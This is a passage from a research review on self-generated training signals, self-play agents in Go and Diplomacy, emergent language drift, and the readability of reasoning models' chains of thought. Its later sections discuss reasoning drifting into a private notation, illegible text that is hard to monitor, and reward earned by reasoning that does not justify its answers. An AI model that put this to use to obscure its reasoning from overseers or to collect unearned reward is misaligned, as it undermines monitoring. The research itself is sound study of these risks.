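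Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, reach the apparently opposite conclusion that shared parameters make wrong votes fairly harmless. They calculated the updates that votes and true answers would produce from the same responses. In the first batch of 256 problems for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 76 had a wrong majority. The update based on votes still favoured the right answer on 82% of those 76, because a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. The wrong votes pushed in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out. In a test with another model, randomly flipping 20% of the true labels did not change the direction of the update. But when they flipped the same share by a rule, taking the reward from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones, the update had little in common with the original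 (a cosine of 0.29, where 1 means the same direction).

The two accounts may be compatible because they cover different time scales. Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first 20 steps of training, when errors were already accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would. A shared error could start small and take hundreds of steps to dominate, but neither study follows one large model through both phases. Even in the short run, training on votes improved accuracy less than training on true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer on 500 test problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers.

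### Gains from random rewards

Early gains do not prove that the votes carried useful information, because some models improve under rewards that carry none. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes how random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500, a popular benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The gain from random rewards did not carry over to Llama or OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse, and it largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen models also improved with rewards for format alone and with deliberately incorrect rewards.

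A reward set by a coin toss is unrelated to a solution's content, so the updates should cancel out on average. One explanation for why Qwen models improve anyway involves clipping, which limits how much one update can change an output's probability. Clipping can bias the updates toward outputs that were already likely, which for Qwen include solutions that reason in the style of computer code. Critics reply that this bias is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

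A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark that had not leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* suggests that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to a problem with the baseline, since one of the original studies left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details.

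*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open. The evidence for leakage is strong enough that a gain on MATH-500 shown only in a Qwen model is weak evidence that a reward works. This weakens the early results for majority voting, many of which used Qwen models, more than it weakens Rahman and colleagues' comparisons across model families.

Information can also enter through the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. Adding an ordinary instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome, even though the "problem" was still a string of random tokens and the reward was still random.

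### Self-play in which the model sets the tasks

Self-play became famous in board games, where people fix the task and the rules determine the winner. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a language model write its own tasks as well as solve them. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and an output. For example, the model might propose a program that multiplies one number by 12 and subtracts another, with the inputs 5 and 17. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 43, which becomes the stored answer. The same model then attempts the task and receives a reward if Python confirms its answer.

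The model also receives a reward for the tasks it proposes. The reward is 0 if the model always or never solves the task, and 1 minus its success rate otherwise. For example, if it succeeds in one of eight attempts, the reward is 0.875. The model sees examples of earlier tasks with an instruction to write something different, and training repeats.

Nobody judges the tasks or solutions, but people made many decisions beforehand. They chose Python, three task types (predict the output, find an input, or write the program) and the formula for rewarding proposed tasks. They banned packages that could damage the system and excluded programs whose output varies between runs. They supplied one seed program, which returns its input, although the model could have started without it. People also wrote much of the text and code from which the base model learned to program.

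After this training, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems. Larger models gained more. Llama-3.1 gained only 3.2 points and sometimes wrote chains of thought that concerned the researchers.

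In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which human decisions keep such a loop stable. They switched off the filter that admits only programs that run and return the same output twice. They also replaced the reward for correct answers with a reward for agreement among the solver's answers. The table shows final accuracy in Python and in a tiny artificial language where every expression has exactly one whole-number result.

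| Filter | Solver's reward | Python (14% before training) | Artificial language (53% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correctness. Without it, solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for correct output also failed in Python, but because the training tasks filled up with programs whose output depended on details such as how the computer displays decimals. The artificial language allows no such ambiguity, and there accuracy stayed near its starting level under the correct-output reward. Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward is enough without the filter therefore applies to Python but not to every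 environment.

When the filter let through just 5% of the failed programs, the gap between agreement and correctness during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems collapsed only when that share reached 40%, so a developer who watched only test scores would have noticed the problem late.

### Repeated training on generated text

A model can also be trained to imitate its predecessor's outputs, with no reward to select among them. Shumailov and colleagues described the resulting loss of diversity in 2024 and named it model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises their analysis of a simple case, which involves repeatedly fitting a bell curve to data and drawing the next generation of data from that curve. The variance eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 points per generation and the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance falls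 by 1% per generation, to 37% of its original value after 100.

Rare expressions are the most likely to be lost. A phrase that occurs in one text in a hundred has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 texts, and a model trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that this setup is unrealistic because developers keep old data. Its experiments confirmed that replacing human data with each generation's output tends to cause collapse, but adding the new output to the original data avoided it. The paper also proved that, in a simple mathematical model, accumulating data this way keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow. Later work found that error similarly levels off when each generation trains on only a sample of the accumulated data.

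Critics answered that collapse persists when real and generated data are mixed, or that accumulating data only delays it. If each generation adds as much text as people originally wrote, the human share falls to 10% after nine generations. Some stability guarantees hold only if that share stays high, and by September 2025 several researchers thought each round might need fresh human data.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as collapse. A limit on average error rules out runaway deterioration, as the reply was meant to show, but rare expressions could still be permanently lost because they contribute little to the average.

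### Stalled progress and lost human influence

Training on self-generated signals can stop improving a model without carrying it away from human judgement, or the reverse, though critics often claim that both happen. In He and colleagues' experiment with 32 problems, training stalled because the votes became nearly unanimous, which left little to learn. The model was still close to the original after 600 steps, with a KL divergence of only 0.057, and its performance on other tests held up.

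Self-play also often stalls. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes the plateau to a decline in the quality of the problems that models set themselves, and *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes it to a drift towards trivial or unsolvable problems. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined *Absolute Zero* models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and concluded that the base model's reasoning limits what self-play can achieve. A model can reach these limits on its ability while its writing remains ordinary.

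A model can improve without people judging its outputs. Majority voting uses no answer key, even in the early steps, when accuracy is rising. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of *Absolute Zero* kept improving beyond 200 steps, also without human judgement of their work. Their scores rose on tests that people wrote, so they moved closer to a human standard of correctness.

Outputs can also drift away from anything people would write. In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues recorded, this happened and the model also lost ability. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a milder case, in which long conversations between language models drift into the same few states whatever the starting topic. KL divergence alone cannot identify this drift, because it also grows when a model learns to answer correctly.

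Checking a model's reasoning reveals problems that are not visible in its score. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to judge whether solutions supported their final answers. A Llama model trained on eight problems quickly earned nearly full reward, but much of its reasoning did not justify its correct answers. The reward was based on known correct answers, so this problem can arise without a self-generated signal. Training a related Llama model to imitate detailed worked solutions before reinforcement learning made its reasoning more faithful and allowed it to improve with majority voting as the reward. The researchers had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so the success of the label-free stage depended partly on earlier labels.

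## Game-playing and communicating agents trained with and without human data

Board games are better than language models for studying where self-play leads without human data. Self-play for language models starts from a base model trained on human text, and the runs are usually too short to show what the training would eventually produce. A board-game program can start from random moves and practise against itself until it beats every human player, without ever seeing a human game. People have also recorded millions of their own games, so researchers can count how often the program picks the move a person chose.

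### Go with and without human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. DeepMind first trained a policy to imitate human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between people. This policy predicted 57% of the moves in games it had not seen. Self-play then produced a policy that won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy.

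During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead through possible moves, using a policy to choose which ones to examine. The imitation policy worked better for this than the self-play policy, although the self-play policy was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suspected the reason was that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled Lee and the commentators. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Search had led the program to a move that people would rarely play, even though the policy guiding the search was trained on human games.

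AlphaGo Zero, the subject of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started from random play and knew only the rules. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. This network matched professional players' moves more often than AlphaGo Zero's did (about 54% of the time, against about 49%), but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for longer, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used much the same training method but started from human games. It also used some hand-designed features, so the margin does not isolate the effect of the human data.

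AlphaGo Zero's 49% match with human moves is high for a program that never saw a human game. They match this often because people and the program play by the same rules for the same goal, and many positions offer only a few good moves. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own variants. It learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn this pattern of repeated threats in their first lessons. Under the counterfactual definition, the record of human play had no influence on AlphaGo Zero, because the program would have been the same if the human games had been different.

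AlphaZero (2018) also applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then a leading program built largely on human knowledge.

### What people can learn from AlphaZero

A program that learns a game without human data might represent it in terms no person would recognise. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested this with linear probes. A probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, fitted to reproduce a known quantity, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the network carries that information in an accessible form. The researchers took concepts from Stockfish's evaluation function, added 116 of their own, and probed every layer of the network for them at many points during a million training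 steps.

Many human chess concepts could be detected in AlphaZero's network. Most were hard to detect until about 32,000 training steps and then became much easier, though some later faded. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network and then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. Its score for material (the total value of the pieces) became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. On these two concepts, the network moved towards human ideas early in training and away from them later.

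A concept may become harder to detect in AlphaZero's network only because the network has developed a better alternative. Researchers examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, so the network's evaluation may already have included the capture. Probes also detect only correlations, and the network does not necessarily use the information they find. AlphaZero's choice of openings also developed differently from that of human players, as it tried different openings at first and played a greater variety of moves.

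Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations of a game. The researchers took the continuation it rated best and several that it rated worse, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations z that satisfies

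v · z(best line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every move along the lines. Among the directions that met these conditions, they chose one with as few non-zero components as possible, so that it would capture one idea and little else.

The next two filters removed all but about 1.75% of the candidate concepts. The first kept a concept only if a separate network that had not learned it improved after training on examples of it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports that this filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones, and it removed 27.1% of the rest.

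Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved positions that called for a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then solved further positions, where they found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found such ideas hard to name without oversimplifying them, and the grandmasters learned from examples instead of explanations. The researchers suspect that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero combines them more freely.

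The study is good evidence that experts can learn something from a program trained without human games, but it does not show how much of AlphaZero's play they could learn. It had only four participants, compared each player with their own earlier results, and counted agreement with AlphaZero as success. The first filter also selected for concepts that are easy to teach. Many of the rejected candidates may have been noise, but some may have been real knowledge that is hard to teach.

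Results from ordinary play support the same conclusion. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better moves and more moves that had never been recorded. But in Go and chess, players can check every idea independently, because a bad plan loses games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that people still find such programs hard to understand, even when they can question them move by move.

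### Diplomacy and rival conventions

Unlike a Go program, a program that plays Diplomacy needs other players to understand it. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but players rarely make progress without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves. When a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares.

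Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). They first tried a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, in which DORA played five strong human players, including the top-ranked one on a popular Diplomacy site. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games, with a standard error of 6 points, and 78% after a correction for luck in its own randomised choices. However, an agent that the researchers trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time.

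In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another, so an agent exactly as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The margins are one standard error.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0 |
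| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% ± 0.7 |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly as an outsider among agents of the other kind, so DORA was not simply weak. Two copies of DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training also did badly as outsiders to each other.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the number of ways players can cooperate. An attack usually needs one unit to move into a province and a neighbouring unit to support it, and the support counts only if it names the exact move the other unit makes. Suppose you and an ally both border an enemy province. If your ally attacks with probability p and otherwise supports you, your support succeeds with probability p and your own attack succeeds with probability 1 − p. If p is above one half, supporting is your better choice, which makes attacking better for your ally. Self-play therefore turns a small accidental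 preference into a fixed rule, and the opposite preference would have produced an opposite rule that worked equally well.

Ten independent choices of this kind allow 1,024 conventions. If self-play settled each choice at random, the result would match the human convention on five of the ten on average, and on all ten in one run out of 1,024. The training signal does not favour the human convention, because an agent that plays only against copies of itself scores the same under any of them.

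Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss do not have this problem. In these games, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent, so it does not matter which equilibrium self-play finds. This is why AlphaGo Zero could train without human games and still beat people, and why DORA could do the same with two players but not with seven.

Conventions probably do not account for the whole gap. An expert who reviewed DORA's games without knowing which agent had played them complained of easily avoidable blunders, even when DORA was working alone. An agent trained from scratch also raised its score against SearchBot from 3.5% to 8.0% after brief training with a better method for finding overlooked moves. DORA's low score was therefore partly due to weak play. The match between agents from the two DORA runs is better evidence for rival conventions,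 since both were trained the same way.

### Why a human starting point is not enough

One remedy is to start self-play from a policy that already imitates people. Bakhtin and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, self-play could change every part of the agent. In the second, the policy trained on human games kept proposing the moves that the agent considered during training. The table shows each agent's score against six copies of SearchBot.

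| Training updates | Everything free to change | Human policy still proposes moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | | 36.3% ± 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 20.5% ± 2.0 | 34.3% ± 2.3 |
| 300,000 | 18.6% ± 2.0 | 28.4% ± 2.3 |

A comparable agent without self-play scored 13.9%, so self-play helped a great deal at first. Further training then reversed some of the gain. The decline in the last column is about 2.4 times its standard error, but the decline in the middle column could be due to chance. The better agent was still far from typical human play. Jacob and colleagues found that it correctly predicted 37.8% of the orders people gave their units, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

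Other teams had seen similar behaviour. In 2019, Paquette and colleagues continued training an imitation policy by self-play and found that cooperation broke down. Their agent did better among self-play agents and worse among agents that imitated people. In 2020, Anthony and colleagues modified self-play to reduce this drift, and their agent beat one trained only by imitation.

### Holding an agent near human play

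Jacob and colleagues included similarity to human play in the agent's objective. Their method, piKL, maximises the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a human imitation policy. Preference training uses the same penalised objective, with β in place of λ, and the optimum has the same form. They applied piKL when the agent chose its moves and did not change how the networks were trained.

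Ordinary tree search has a similar effect in chess and Go if a policy trained on human games guides it. Adding search to an imitation model raised the share of moves it predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for strong amateur chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. With such settings, search also beat the plain imitation models in more than 85% of games. The likely reason is that good players plan ahead, which an imitation model does poorly. When the search gave little weight to the human policy, accuracy fell to 52.4% in chess and 57.1% in Go, below that of imitation alone. Optimising for results therefore made the programs play more like people only up to a point.

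Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the penalty into self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, keeps the same human policy as its reference throughout training and uses several values of λ at once. If people choose a certain move 1% of the time and the usual alternative 99% of the time, and the rare move raises the expected score by 5 percentage points, the optimal policy plays the rare move 1.6% of the time at λ = 0.1, 60% at λ = 0.01, and practically always at λ = 0.0001.

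Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves using a mixture of these penalty values, so it models them as ranging from ordinary people to players who calculate almost perfectly. For its own moves after the first turn, it uses the smallest value, 0.0001, which hardly restrains its choices directly. Human play influences those choices mainly through its predictions of the other players' moves and through networks trained on games in which every player stayed fairly close to human habits.

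The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The ranking below covers the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings adjusted for the strength of a player's opponents and the country the player was assigned.

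| Participant | Average score | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-rated person | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how small λ could become in training, with a minimum of 0.01 for High and 0.0001 for Low. Diplodocus-High scored 14 percentage points higher than DORA, with a standard error of about 5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of the top players is much less certain, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that their results do not prove that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players. DORA's score of 13% is close to an equal share, so it was mediocre against people but not hopeless.

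BRBot learned the best reply to a fixed policy that imitates people. Its score in games with people was too close to the Diplodocus agents' scores to tell which agent was better. But in a larger test against other programs, it scored 18% and the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, each with a standard error of 1 point. The researchers think BRBot overfitted to the imitation policy, which blunders more than people do. A policy trained against a reward model can overfit to that model in much the same way.

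Three expert players reviewed games with the agents' names removed. All three picked one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and as the one they would most like as a partner. They disagreed sharply about details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak. One expert wrote that DORA tried to cooperate but seemed to misjudge what people were likely to do. In one game, it repeatedly moved as if a neighbour would not attack, but the neighbour attacked.

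The training curves show drift most directly. At intervals during training, the researchers measured how often each agent's most probable order matched the one a person gave, in about 630 human games withheld from training. They also measured its score against six human-like agents. Two unpenalised agents, DORA and one that started from human play, diverged from human moves as training went on. Diplodocus-High's accuracy stayed close to the imitation policy's, while its score rose well above those of the unpenalised agents. In this game, then, staying close to human play did not make an agent weaker.

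Later in 2022, Meta extended the approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. Its agent Cicero chose plans with a version of piKL and wrote messages with a language model trained on human games. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than double the human players' average. Cicero needed human data for its language as well as its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues had already said that an agent trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

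### When agents change the language they share

Experiments on language drift test a milder case, in which agents begin with English and then train on a task. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 written negotiations between people. Each pair had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each person had private values for the items. The researchers trained an agent to imitate the dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to increase the value of the items it obtained.

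The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they kept the agent's partner fixed during this stage, because the language diverged from English when both agents learned. One line from such a run, "balls have zero to me to me to me", became famous in the press, along with a misleading story that Facebook had shut the system down in alarm. With a fixed partner and regular returns to imitation training, the language stayed closer to English. The agent then clearly outscored its imitation-trained partner, but it did no better with human partners than an agent trained only by imitation, partly because fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

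A translation game makes the loss of meaning easier to measure. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one agent translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. Both agents first learned to translate from human examples, then trained with a reward that depended only on the German. The German improved, but the quality of the English, measured against human translations, fell by roughly half. The English had become a code that carried the information the second agent needed. Because both agents were learning, the code could change as long as they changed together.

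The researchers tried two remedies. One rewarded English to which a separately trained language model assigned a high probability. This kept the sentences fluent, but a fluent sentence can still be about the wrong thing. The sentences were captions of photographs, so the other remedy required the English to identify the right photograph. The two together worked best. Fluency and meaning can evidently drift separately, so training for one is not enough to preserve the other.

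Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, found another way that agents' language can drift from human usage. In their game, a speaker describes one of several images and a listener has to pick it out. Even if the description is grammatical and true of the image, the pair may come to use it in a way that a person would not understand. For example, they might use "a man in a field" to mean one particular image when it fits two of them equally well. To reduce this drift, the researchers froze a captioning model trained on human language, sampled several captions from it, and trained only the part that chooses among them. Human listeners understood this speaker better than the alternatives. The speaker can only choose captions that the human-trained model would already write. This protects the grammar well but still allows some drift in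 how the pair uses the captions.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) instead alternate task training with imitation. They copy an agent, train the copy on the task for a while, and then train the original to imitate a limited sample of the copy's sentences. The next round starts from the updated original. The idea comes from research on how languages pass between generations. Odd usages that appear in only a few sentences are hard to learn from a small sample, so they tend to disappear, while regular usage survives. Repeated imitation also removes rare expressions in model collapse, but there the loss is harmful. In the translation game, the method reduced drift and improved the German translations. A follow-up by the same group found that the model still came to assign lower probability to real human text. Mixing human examples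 into self-play avoided this problem, but training could collapse late in the run. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

Each of these remedies reintroduces human language, through a fixed partner, a language model, captions or fresh examples. Seeded iterated learning uses human language only at the start, and it was the remedy whose output gradually became less like human text.

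### How far this carries over to language models

A language model trained to solve mathematics problems for a verifiable reward resembles AlphaGo Zero more than DORA, because no partner has to understand its reasoning. It can use any convention that leads to the right answer, so there is little reason to expect its reasoning to stay readable. DORA's private conventions lowered its score when it played with others, but a reward based only on the final answer would not fall if a model's chain of thought drifted into a private notation.

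The model also has a partner in a limited sense, because it reads its own chain of thought to produce the answer. The writer and reader are the same network, so training changes them together. In the translation game, too, the English was free to change because its only reader was learning at the same time. If a new notation helped the model, no other agent would have to learn it.

However, a language model starts much closer to human usage than any of these agents did. The agents in the drift experiments were small networks that had learned English from thousands of dialogues or captions, or at most from a modest translation corpus. A current model learns from vastly more text, and ordinary English already works well for its reasoning, so a checker's reward puts little pressure on that English to change. Diplomacy agents that started from human play did drift, but they could score higher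 by adapting to each other. A penalty on length might create a comparable incentive for a language model.

The KL penalty may be less useful in other domains than it was in Diplomacy. It improved Diplodocus's score because the agent's opponents were people or imitations of people, which made human habits useful. In mathematics, closeness to human wording has no such value, and a developer who measures only accuracy may see no reason to preserve it. The experts' disagreements also show that keeping Diplodocus close to human moves did not always make its plans clear. Researchers have since trained chess agents alongside weaker partners, which rewards play that the partner can follow.

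The argument from rival conventions applies most directly where developers train several language models to work together and reward only the joint result. Both sides of the conversation can then change, as in the negotiation experiment, and groups of models trained separately could develop different conventions. In Diplomacy, comparing separate runs revealed such differences without any human judge. Developers could run the same test on language models by pairing a model from one run with partners from another and checking whether they work together as well as models from the same run do.

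## Measurements of how readable reasoning models' text is

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned more like AlphaGo Zero than most language models do. Its reasoning often mixed languages and was hard to read, and DeepSeek tried to correct these problems in R1.

### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek started R1 on examples of readable reasoning and also added a language-consistency reward to its reinforcement learning. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, and it is added to the reward for the answer. On an English problem, a solution with 30% of its words in Chinese gets 0.7, while a wholly English one gets 1. In the pencil problem, that difference of 0.3 would raise the odds of the plain correct solution over the mixed one from 15:1 to about 50:1 at β = 0.25.

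People's dislike of mixed languages therefore influenced R1's reasoning, through a rule simple enough for a program to apply. DeepSeek reported that the rule slightly reduced performance. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) take this as a hint that mixing may help a model reason, but they also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that answers to logic puzzles were more accurate without mixing. Another possible explanation for DeepSeek's result is that any second reward gives the training something other than correctness to optimise.

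### Where languages mix

Wang and colleagues tested R1, reasoning models from Alibaba and Google, and several smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's outputs, a process known as distillation. A program identified the language of each line of reasoning, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the shares:

entropy = − sum over languages of share × log(share).

The entropy is 0 when every line is in the same language. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.33 when 90% of lines are in English and 10% are in Chinese. The table gives the entropy for prompts in different languages, on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth.

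| Model | English | Chinese | French | Arabic | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
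| The same, distilled from R1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

English prompts produced almost no language mixing in any of these models. On average, all three smaller models mixed languages more after distillation, although distillation trains by imitation, without a reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's distillation data was mostly English and Chinese, which would make the models more likely to use those languages when reasoning about a French or Arabic prompt. DeepSeek has not published the data's composition.

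Language mixing also increased with difficulty. The distilled Llama model's entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 at high school level and 0.39 at college level. Final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt. The researchers attribute this difference between reasoning and answers to training that focuses on the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained.

The researchers tested whether the choice of language affects accuracy by blocking every token outside a chosen script while the model reasoned. Restricting models to Latin or Chinese characters raised accuracy by as much as 110%. This does not settle whether mixing languages itself helps, because a model restricted to the Latin alphabet can still mix English with French. Entropy also doesn't measure readability, since a page of random English words has an entropy of zero, and someone who knows both languages can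 follow a solution that alternates between English and Chinese.

### Ratings by a judge model

A more direct approach is to have another model rate how hard the text is to follow. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) did this for 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The others were two models distilled from R1 and two ordinary chat models.

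Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote unreadable passages, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. On a chemistry question, R1 wrote "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" in the middle of otherwise relevant reasoning. The chat model DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1 and R1-Zero, almost never did this, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause. Later parts of a chain of thought were much less readable than the beginning. The models also wrote less readable text on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length. Model size had little effect on readability across all the models, but among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to write less readable text.

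Higher scores on Jose's scale mean less readable text, and passages scoring above 5 are difficult to monitor. R1-Zero averaged 4.59 and R1 4.30, so DeepSeek's two remedies made little difference on this measure. One possible reason is that a language-consistency reward does not penalise nonsense made of English words. Some researchers who use R1 regularly doubt these scores, because they find its reasoning almost always readable. They first suspected that the companies hosting the models had run faulty copies, but Jose's reply made this less likely.

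Jose also tested whether the unreadable text contributes to the answer. He cut QwQ's chain of thought at the first passage that scored 6 or more, gave the text before it to another copy of the model, and made that copy answer without further reasoning. Accuracy fell by 53%. Elsewhere he describes a 36% increase in incorrect answers. The two figures agree if accuracy fell by 36 percentage points from about 68%, since 36 is 53% of 68.

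The fall in accuracy reflects more than the value of the unreadable passages. The cut removed everything after the first such passage, including any later readable text, and stopped the model before it had finished. Cutting a fully readable chain of thought at the same point would also lower accuracy. A comparison that removed equal amounts of readable and unreadable text would separate the effect of losing unreadable text from the effect of cutting the reasoning short.

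In a second test, Jose sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and compared readability with correctness within each question. The average correlation was 0.061, close to zero. If unreadable reasoning were generally more effective than English, the less readable attempts should have been right more often. The test could miss a benefit if QwQ mostly produces unreadable text when an attempt is already going badly.

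### Usefulness to weaker models

Fluent text can also leave out steps a reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026) measure this with what they call transfer utility, which is whether a weaker model can finish a task when given an incomplete chain of thought from a stronger one. In the pencil problem, "60 pencils in all, then subtract" would help a weak model more than "straightforward" alone.

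Across 84,000 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models on three tasks, text from the best-performing and the most efficient models ranked lowest for readability. Transfer utility predicted how well weak monitors could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but was less predictive when the reasoning depended on facts. Scores from widely available reward models did not reliably track transfer utility, so training against one of these models would not necessarily produce reasoning that a weaker reader could use.

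This ranking concerns missing steps, which are a different fault from R1's strings of random words. A strong model may skip steps it does not need to write down, and a weak model then fails because it lacks that information. Jose's judge could rate such text as perfectly readable.

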